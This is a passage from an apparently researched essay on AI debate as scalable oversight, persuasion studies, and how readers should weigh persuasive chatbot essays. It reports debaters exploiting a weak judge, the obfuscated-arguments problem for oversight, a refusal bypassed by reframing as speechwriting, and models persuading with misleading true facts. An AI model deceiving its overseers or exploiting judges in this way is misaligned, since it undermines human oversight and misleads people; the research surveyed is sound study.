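| Sided with the narrator, whichever party was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row is a real improvement, since the order of the options is irrelevant to which one is right. But a model that always recommended the stricter option would also give the same verdict when the options were swapped, and it could still be wrong. The trained model sided with whoever told the story almost as often as before. Its score on choosing the morals of fables fell by 3.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8), a small drop that probably isn't due to chance in which fables the researchers used. That task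 is also partly a test of reading.

Training did not make the model more consistent at its other task, comparing pairs of human arguments. Its preference changed with their order in 29.9 percent of cases before training and 38.5 percent after. The researchers also got consistent verdicts without training, by showing the model four worked examples. Its verdicts then changed with the order of the options only 2.1 percent of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of posts.

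So rewarding a model for good arguments can leave its moral judgment no better. This is less surprising given that the training rewarded a strong case for whichever theory the prompt assigned, regardless of whether the verdict was correct. A student of Protagoras might have practised speeches in much the same way, for whichever side he was given. The model never had to compare a Kantian answer with a utilitarian one and work out which was right. Aristotle thought the benefit of arguing both sides came from that comparison, so this training did not test his view.

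De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, so larger models might behave differently, and they ran each version of the training once. Because the model judged its own arguments, the researchers can't tell whether the decisive style comes from self-judging or would result from any reward for argument quality. No human rated the trained model's arguments, so they may have improved only by the model's own standard.

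### Changing a model's verdict

The judge in Carro and colleagues' debates mostly kept to one answer, but models often change their answers when another model argues with them directly. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to comply with possibly unsafe requests. They then had another model argue with it for up to ten rounds and asked the questions again.

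GPT-5 changed its answers in 54.7 percent of cases after a debate in which each side tried to convince the other, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 24.9 percent. When only the other model tried to persuade, using information, the figures were 72.7 and 27.2 percent. The two models differed much less when they had to choose an action instead of stating a view. About 40 percent of their choices changed after a debate, so the view a model states after an argument is an imperfect guide to what it will do.

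Some answers would have changed anyway, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. In another experiment, four other models changed their answers on between 4 and 13 percent of dilemmas when the researchers repeated the question. GPT-5 changed its answers too often for this variation to explain most of the changes. But a good argument should change some answers. Geng and colleagues measured movement away from the first answer, which doesn't show whether the second was better.

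In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested whether the content of the arguments made the difference. He gave five models 30 disputed questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side. In one format, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with that side on 47 percent of the questions, up from 3 percent. The whole increase disappeared when he replaced the arguments with ones about a different question, which suggests that the model was responding to the content. But in several formats, arguments about another question in the same broad category moved the two smallest models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, just as easily. These two may have been responding partly to a run of agreeable statements, relevant or not.

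Models' verdicts can also change when nobody adds an argument. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had models judge 2,939 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts, hardly more than repeating the question would. Retelling the same events from another point of view, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases, altered 24.3 percent. When narrators added that they had done nothing wrong, the models often blamed them more.

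The instructions affected the verdicts even more than the story did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model was asked to explain its verdict before or after giving it, and where the instructions appeared in the prompt. Verdicts under two such arrangements agreed only 67.6 percent of the time. A person who asks a model which of two moral arguments is stronger should therefore ask in several different ways before giving the answer much weight.

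### People who take the advice

Models' verdicts are useful to researchers because they are cheap, but moral advice also affects the people who read it. In 2023 Krügel and colleagues showed people ready-made advice on dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report that readers' judgments in that study moved towards whatever the advice recommended. They wanted to know whether the same would happen with more ordinary decisions.

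In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. One passage says that keeping the promise will build trust and bring more joy than the money could. The other says that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle will probably understand.

The first experiment had 189 participants in the UK. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the altruistic advice. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy made no detectable difference. Participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Nobody in this experiment answered without advice, so the altruistic advice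 could have produced most of the difference in answers.

In the second experiment, 490 people first talked with the chatbot about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to be useless, and it told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants then answered the dilemma before and after reading the chatbot's advice on it, and the selfish passages made their answers more selfish. Advice from the chatbot that had been useless was about as persuasive as advice from the one that had been sensible throughout.

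A third experiment compared advice given with good reasons, with absurd reasons and with no reasons. Good reasons did not make the advice more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot one answer at a time, as long as the answer seems good enough.

If a bare recommendation works as well as a reasoned one, some of an argument's apparent persuasiveness comes from being told what to do. Participants also read advice for only one side. Someone who asked for both sides would get two opposite recommendations and might have to pay more attention to the reasons.

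### Balance by design

Some models offer both sides unasked because their developers train them to. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic wants its model Claude to give balanced information on political questions, to avoid volunteering opinions, and to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept. Anthropic includes these aims in the instructions Claude receives at the start of every conversation in the company's app. Since early 2024, it has also rewarded Claude in training for answers that fit certain character traits. One of these traits is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

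To measure the result, Anthropic sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, for example one for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Another model then grades the two answers together. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics in November 2025, with these results:

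| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

All of these models now have successors. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, performed similarly to its earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. OpenAI runs its own tests and found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

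Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. To check its grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the two models apply a similar standard, though most people might apply a different one. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude seems to put more weight than GPT-5 on whether the two answers are comparable in substance and presentation. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its test mainly covers American politics and includes only single replies to short prompts.

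A high score means a model will write two essays of similar depth, with evidence of similar strength. The test doesn't measure whether readers find the essays equally convincing. It also can't show that the question is evenly balanced, because a model that follows its training will produce a matching pair whether or not it is.

Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives only where there is no factual or moral consensus, so Claude is not supposed to balance a well-established fact against a mistake. Someone still has to decide which moral questions are open, and the usual test is whether people currently disagree about them. By that test, an even-handed American model in 1850 would presumably have argued both for and against slavery.

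Businesses that build services on Claude can also easily remove this balance. They don't have to follow Anthropic's standards for even-handedness, and within its usage policy they can set the model up to reflect their own values. Their customers may then hear only one side.

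## Whether true claims keep an advantage when machines argue

Aristotle claimed that the truth is easier to argue for. Experimenters can test this by having two equally skilled speakers debate a question with a known answer. Two copies of the same language model are about as evenly matched as speakers can be, and since 2024 several groups have had them debate in front of human and machine judges. Other researchers have had a single model argue with thousands of people. True claims have done better in the debates than in these conversations.

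### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which said the most useful true things, and one system's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

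In one example, two debaters argue about where a judge should go on vacation, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The judge leans toward Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of the many possible lines of argument, in which each statement is the best available reply to the last. If both debaters are strong, the way this line ends is evidence of how the others would have ended.

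The theory behind this comes from computer science. Suppose that Alice makes a statement *x* about a question *q*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge applies some quick test *H*. Alice can be sure of winning if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Longer debates add more turns to this formula, which lets perfect debaters settle questions far beyond the judge's ability. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. If her total is wrong, her count for the lower or upper half of the range must also be wrong. Bob says which one, Alice divides that half again, and after about thirty steps they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime.

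This works because Bob can find the part of the range where the lie is, and the judge can check the last step. Neither is guaranteed in an ordinary argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls a major obstacle for the theory the obfuscated arguments problem: a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that the opponent can't efficiently refute. One example would be a long proof with one bad step that the honest debater can't find, even though they know the conclusion is false. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the assumption about lying holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

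Irving and colleagues tried the game on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. Then two debaters who could see the whole picture, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The debater arguing for the right digit won 88.9 percent of the time. This fell to 74.4 percent when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and could wait to see which mistake the judge was most likely to make. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Irving and colleagues note that debate would be useless for deciding how a coin landed if the judge never saw the coin.

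### Stories the judges had not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the story, argued for three rounds. A program marked every quotation that really appeared in the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those.

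Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, correct half the time, while the judge questions it. Human judges got 60 percent of the questions right without help, 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent with a debate. For model judges the figures were 48, 54 and 76 percent. The researchers estimate that people who had read the stories would get at least 89 percent right, so debate closed most of the gap between them and the unaided human judges.

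They also made the speakers more persuasive, by having a model write several versions of each argument and choosing the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. When human judges of a debate chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

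Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and models of equal or lesser ability were the judges. Debate beat consultancy on every set, though they admit that a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. On questions about an article that only the debaters could see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article helped more. On the other questions, debate was slightly better than letting the judge answer alone, or no better. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, it did worse after a debate.

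All the debaters that Kenton and colleagues tested were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Aristotle would predict this, but as with the moral dilemmas, the judge may often have agreed with the winning side from the start. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's lead over consultancy shrinks once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding evidence and not by making judges better at checking it.

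### Contested and unfamiliar facts

People already have opinions about many facts, but not about the plots of stories they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite reference sources.

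Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultations with a single adviser. People with mainstream views and people without them each gained about seven points from debate. Rahman and colleagues also report a benefit of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views, but this is the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultation. About half of that difference comes from the 7.5-point fall in their accuracy after consultation.

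The lone advisers were very persuasive. When an adviser disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched in 75 percent of sessions if the adviser was right and in 51 percent if the adviser was wrong. So the truth seems to have had some advantage even without a debate, though judges may also have held their answers more firmly when they were correct. That advantage gave judges little protection from wrong advisers, who still succeeded about half the time.

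Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, and 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment. The results for human judges in the three studies were as follows:

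| Experiment | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

(Khan and colleagues measured unaided accuracy in separate sessions.)

The gain in the last row is statistically significant (p = 0.028) but less impressive because the judges started out below chance. The exact percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, they would have got about 46 right, and 53 on its own is not clearly better than that. Other participants, who read a debate before discussing it in a group, went from 52 to 63 percent, which makes it more likely that debate helped.

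Debate did not reliably help machine judges. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85 to 79 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, which might be due to chance (p = 0.07), and from 72 to 48 percent for a small version of Gemma 3. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic, it chose the right answer 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after.

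They also had panels of seven machine judges discuss a debate after reading it. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong answer 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong answer 27.8 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that the first result could challenge the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But it may mean only that the copies with false beliefs followed their instructions more rigidly.

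### One machine with nobody to answer it

In most conversations with a chatbot, nobody argues the other side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each model tried to persuade the person of an assigned position, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the models moved people's opinions afterwards by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

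Instructing the model to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to their moral values. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. But the model's claims were also less accurate. With the instruction to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Across all the models, 81 percent of claims were accurate. The combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimate to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

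This doesn't mean the false claims made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of good ones. Listeners weren't less persuaded when this happened, so a model could become more persuasive by adding claims without checking them.

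Most of those issues were matters of policy, so the researchers could check the models' claims but not their conclusions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) checked both. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false.

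The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced much the same result. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model's arguments as stronger than did people who heard the case against it.

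Two results suggested that the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. In the fourth, hearing the case against the theory made people much less willing to post something supporting it, while hearing the case for it made little difference to what they would post. Perhaps people were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they would tell a researcher they believed.

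Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against the conspiracy theory still lowered belief by 11 points, but its arguments for the theory now raised belief by only 4.6. The weaker effect came partly from conversations in which the model looked for true evidence and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64 percent of its earlier effect. It persuaded people largely by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out the context, so checking each sentence would have turned up little to object to.

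### Speed and skill

The experiments so far don't show what happens when one side has a much better speaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The humans and the AI models talked separately to members of the public about British policies, instead of debating each other, and the researchers measured how much each person's opinion changed.

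The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three debaters returned for coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and pace, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. This also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

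Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims they made predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

The AI also did better than professional fundraisers in a test with real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

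A person who argues slowly for a true claim may lose to a machine that argues quickly for a false one. When copies of the same model debate, neither has an advantage in speed. If having the right answer gives a debater 50 extra points on the Elo scale, an opponent rated 50 points higher would offset that advantage.

### What protects the truth

The clearest evidence that an opponent helps comes from Khan and colleagues, whose model judge became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy when the speakers were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found something similar when a model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Adding an opposing model made judges much more likely to notice when that answer was wrong, but slightly less accurate when it was right. An opponent is therefore worth having if the first speaker is wrong often enough, but could make judges less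 accurate if that speaker is nearly always right.

An opponent is not enough if the judge can't check anything. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was correct. The other debater could object, but a judge who hadn't read the story would have only one debater's word against the other's. Verified quotations may be why debate helped so much more in their experiment than in Rahman and colleagues'. There, the debaters cited sources, but the judges had their own opinions and no program to check the quotations. The experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

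Kenton and colleagues found that a judge who can read the source does better still, but such a judge has less need for the debate. Experiments that hide the text from the judge therefore make debate look more useful than it would be when everyone has the same information.

The judge's ability also matters. Debate tended not to help the weakest machine judges, and it sometimes harmed a judge about as capable as the debaters. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. They admit that human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since debate helped them even though the gap in ability between them and the debaters was presumably the largest.

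Most of these experiments instructed models to win debates but did not train them to do so. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a form of training, which gives a debater many chances to learn what deceives its judge. According to Carro and colleagues' review, one group that trained debaters with a weak model as the judge got better answers in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

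### Questions without an answer key

All these measures of accuracy require someone to know the correct answer. When the models in the earlier experiment debated moral dilemmas, the researchers could record which side won but could not check whether that side was right.

Experimenters could try moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. But whoever judged the debate would know the agreed answer too, and might choose it regardless of what the debaters said. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the story from the judges. Hiding the facts of a bribery case wouldn't solve it, because adults already know that people think bribery is wrong.

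In the debates about digits, primes and stories, each disagreement could be narrowed to a pixel, a number or a quotation that the judge could check, and a false answer risked contradicting it. But the two fathers in Antiphon already agreed about how the javelin struck the boy. A good debate might narrow their dispute to whether someone who runs into danger is responsible for his own death. The judge would then have to consult his own sense of responsibility, which the fathers were trying to influence.

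Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone might accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wondered whether people would let an argument change their mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested testing whether a debate of two or three steps reduces bias on a subject where people judging alone are prone to it. For example, if judges favoured the party who shared their nationality, researchers could swap the parties' nationalities and count how many verdicts changed. This would show whether debate reduced that bias, but an unbiased judge can still be wrong about what the parties owe each other.

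Many moral disagreements also depend partly on facts, such as whether children born to a brother and sister are more often ill. Debate may help people judge those facts about as much as it helped them judge claims about masks. Extending the results to the rest of a moral disagreement requires assuming that people recognize a better moral argument much as they recognize a better-supported reading of a story, and none of these experiments tested that.

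## What two persuasive arguments from one machine give reason to believe

Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat can get a good essay for each answer within a minute. If both essays convince her, she might suspend judgment because the reasons on each side seem equally strong. She might discount both, because a persuasive essay is weak evidence when its source can argue persuasively for anything. Or she might decide that each essay contains a point that matters, and try to weigh the two against each other.

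### The case for each response

Suspending judgment makes most sense if the two essays have equal rational weight, so that the reader has no reason to prefer either. In *Against Pyrrhonian Equipollence*, Button (2008) distinguishes having equal rational weight from merely being equally persuasive.

The reader also knows that two short essays omit most of what people have written about the question. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this the problem of unpossessed evidence. In a review of Ballantyne's book *Knowing Our Limits*, Fantl (2020) explains that anyone who is not a serious expert can expect there to be evidence against her view that she could not answer. Ballantyne thinks that knowing this should usually lower her confidence.

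A person can suspend judgment and still keep investigating the question. Machuca discusses Matthew McGrath's proposal to reserve "suspension" for putting off a judgment until one is better placed to make it, and to call someone agnostic if her present evidence favours neither side. A reader who wants to find out how farmers treat pigs before making up her mind is suspending judgment in McGrath's sense.

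The best-known case for discounting is Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a pseudohistory of the ancient world, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. The rebuttals to those rebuttals convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds. He stopped changing his mind only after he read other cranks, who traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the earth's orbit, or a lost civilization of the Ice Age. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories could not all be true. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

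A chatbot lets anyone make the same discovery in a few minutes. If two essays reach contradictory conclusions, at least one conclusion is false, so at least half of the convincing essays a chatbot writes in such pairs support something false. In an early conversation posted online as *Arguing all sides with ChatGPT*, a user asked for an essay concluding that AI poses no danger at all. ChatGPT refused and called the request irresponsible. The user then told it to act as a speechwriter, and it wrote a speech calling the idea of an existential danger absurd. It then wrote speeches for three more clients, including one who wanted a worldwide ban on more advanced systems and one who opposed any pause. If ChatGPT had kept refusing to argue for one side, the refusal might have been weak evidence, at least about what its developers believed, but the user got around it with one more message.

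One reason to weigh two opposed arguments is that both can be right about what matters. The advice about selling a laptop to an uncle was an example, since keeping a promise does build trust and an extra hundred dollars is useful. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that questions on which reasonable people can reasonably disagree often have no single correct moral answer. Of the 69 papers they surveyed that test the moral competence of language models, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, and only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. They want researchers to pay more attention to the quality of a model's reasoning. On their view, we should more or less expect a hard moral question to produce two persuasive essays.

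But a model can also write a persuasive essay for taking a bribe. The money might pay for a child's operation, which is a real reason to take it, but taking it would still be wrong. So two persuasive essays may show that both sides have real reasons behind them, but not that the two sides are close in strength.

### What a persuasive essay does to a belief

Suspending and discounting give different results, and some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a chatbot, asked to argue for a claim, writes a persuasive essay 95 percent of the time if the claim is true and 95 percent of the time if it is false. A reader was already 90 percent confident in the claim for other reasons. After reading the essay, her confidence should be

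(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.9

which is exactly what it was before. An equally persuasive essay on the other side, from the same chatbot, leaves it at 0.9 too. It is easy to slip from "the arguments are equal" to "the chances are equal", but the second doesn't follow. Even if both essays have real evidential weight, say three to one for the claim and three to one against it, they cancel out and leave the reader with whatever confidence her other reasons gave her. Balance alone therefore doesn't require her to suspend judgment.

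Suppose that she started with no view, and that the first essay raised her confidence from 0.5 to 0.9. She must have treated the essay as nine times as likely to exist if the claim was true as if it was false. Then she learns that the chatbot would have written an equally persuasive essay either way. That ratio should have been one, so her confidence should go back to 0.5. What she has learned undercuts her belief without suggesting that the claim is false. She doesn't have to read the opposing essay if she has good reason to think that the chatbot could write one just as persuasive.

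Many beliefs come from more than one source. In the last row of this table, the reader starts at 0.8 because of other evidence and treats the essay as favouring the claim by three to one.

| Where the belief came from | Confidence after the essay | Confidence after learning that such essays are uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasons only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The essay only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.80 |

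People often can't tell which row describes them. Someone may have read an essay about farming ten years ago and now remember only its conclusion, which feels like something she has always known.

The calculation assumes the same figure for true and false claims. The study of conspiracy theories, in which a lone model was about as persuasive on either side, suggests that this is plausible. Where true claims are easier to argue persuasively, a persuasive essay is slightly stronger evidence. A reader who found the better-supported essay more convincing six times in ten could raise her probability for the side she preferred from 0.5 to 0.6. For moral claims, the calculation also assumes that some are true and others false, which not everyone accepts.

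### What the essay contains

So far the reader has used only the fact that a chatbot produced something persuasive, as if she had never looked inside it. If she can check the premises and the steps, she can learn much more. Fantl mentions trick proofs that 2 = 1, and a standard one begins with two equal numbers, *a* and *b*, neither of them zero:

1. a = b
2. a² = ab
3. a² − b² = ab − b²
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
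5. a + b = b
6. 2b = b, so 2 = 1

The fifth line comes from dividing both sides by *a* − *b*, which is zero. Anyone who sees this knows the proof fails, whoever wrote it. Likewise, someone who has checked every line of a valid proof can accept it regardless of how many bad proofs its author could have written.

Checking can help even when it is less reliable than this. Suppose that a reader's careful check finds no fault in 60 percent of the arguments she reads for true claims, and in 20 percent of those for false claims. She checks two opposed essays, and only the one in favour survives. If her success in checking one essay doesn't depend on her success with the other, the result favours the claim by

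(0.6 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.4) = 6

to one. A reader who began at 0.5 should now be about 86 percent confident, although both essays seemed equally persuasive on a first reading.

A reader can usually check only part of a moral argument. She can look up the factual premises and see whether the conclusion follows, but she has to test a moral premise against her judgments about other cases, and those may be wrong. She also has to watch for omissions, since a model can mislead people with true sentences. The opposing essay can help her find them, because its author had every reason to mention what the first essay left out. Reading both essays can therefore help even someone who ignores how convincing they feel.

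### Trusting the firm judgment

The British philosopher G. E. Moore thought it could be perfectly reasonable to find nothing wrong with an argument and still not believe its conclusion. He was answering skeptics who said that a person doesn't know he isn't dreaming, and that if he doesn't know this, he doesn't know he is standing up. Moore accepted the second premise but argued that since he knew he was standing up, he also knew he wasn't dreaming. Lecture notes from De Anza College quote his remark that one argument is "just as good as the other" unless his opponent can give better reasons for his own premise. Notes from the University of Hong Kong quote another essay, in which Moore says he is more certain of knowing that "this is a pencil" than of any of the skeptic's assumptions.

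Suppose a valid argument has three premises, each of which seems 90 percent likely. The chance that at least one is false is then no more than 30 percent, so the conclusion must be at least 70 percent likely. Someone who thinks the conclusion is only 5 percent likely has to revise either that judgment or her confidence in the premises. Logic doesn't determine which she should revise, but Moore would keep whichever was more certain.

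Fantl draws a related distinction between *targeted* and *holistic* answers to an argument. A person who finds the division by zero in the trick proof has a targeted answer. A person who can't find the mistake but knows that 2 is not 1 has a holistic answer, because she can infer from everything else she knows that there must be a mistake. Fantl thinks many people have holistic answers to arguments against their controversial beliefs, including the belief that sexual orientation is morally neutral.

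McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, opens with Moore's question of how anyone is to decide which of two things it is rational to be most certain of. McPherson concludes that Moore's strategy is less promising in ethics than against the skeptics Moore had in mind. This seems right for many moral questions. Nobody profits from believing that Moore is holding a pencil, and people from other countries would agree that he is. But a slaveowner who felt more certain that slavery was acceptable than of any premise in an argument against it profited from his belief, and people from other countries would not all have agreed with him. The strategy is much stronger for a judgment like "it is wrong to torture children for fun", which almost everyone accepts and hardly anyone has a selfish reason to accept. A reader who can't find the flaw in a chatbot's essay defending torture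 should assume that there is one.

### Objections from philosophers who never lived

Ballantyne argues in the opposite direction. Pigliucci (2012), in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, reports a talk in which Ballantyne asked his audience to think of people who could have been philosophers but chose other careers or died young. Ballantyne said that if a group of them had examined your best arguments for some philosophical belief, they would very likely have given you a good reason to abandon it. He argued that you lack that reason only because of an accident of history, so you should take seriously the possibility that your belief is not rational.

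He answered several objections in the talk. One was that philosophers who used your methods would agree with you, and he replied that shared methods don't guarantee agreement. Another was that you might already have a conclusive argument. Perhaps you do, he said, but you would also need reasons to think it is conclusive. A third was that the missing philosophers would supply answers as well as objections, so the two would cancel out. According to Fantl's summary of the later book, Ballantyne thinks this would only leave you uncertain about which were correct.

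The reply to the third objection depends on where the belief came from. If the missing objections and the missing answers are equally good, they should cancel out and leave the belief with whatever other support it has. Someone who believes a subtle theory of free will solely because of one argument could lose much of her reason to believe it, but someone who thinks cruelty is wrong would not, because her belief never depended on an argument that an absent philosopher might refute. Button similarly objects to Sextus' appeal to undiscovered counterarguments, arguing that the mere possibility of error is not a reason to think a claim is false. Ballantyne partly answers this by saying that the objections are likely, not merely possible.

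Pigliucci asked "so what?" He argued that counterfactual philosophers don't exist and nobody can find out what they would have said, so philosophers can only go on answering the objections real people make. Ballantyne told Pigliucci that he wanted to argue for more humility without going as far as outright skepticism.

Language models weaken Pigliucci's complaint somewhat. Anyone can now ask for twenty objections to a belief and get some that no living philosopher has bothered to make. But a machine-written objection is usually weaker evidence against the belief than one from a competent philosopher, because the philosopher would probably not have raised an objection she thought was bad. A model asked for twenty objections will usually produce twenty, good or not. They are worth reading for what they contain, but the length of the list is not evidence against the belief.

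### Whether discounting makes people dogmatic

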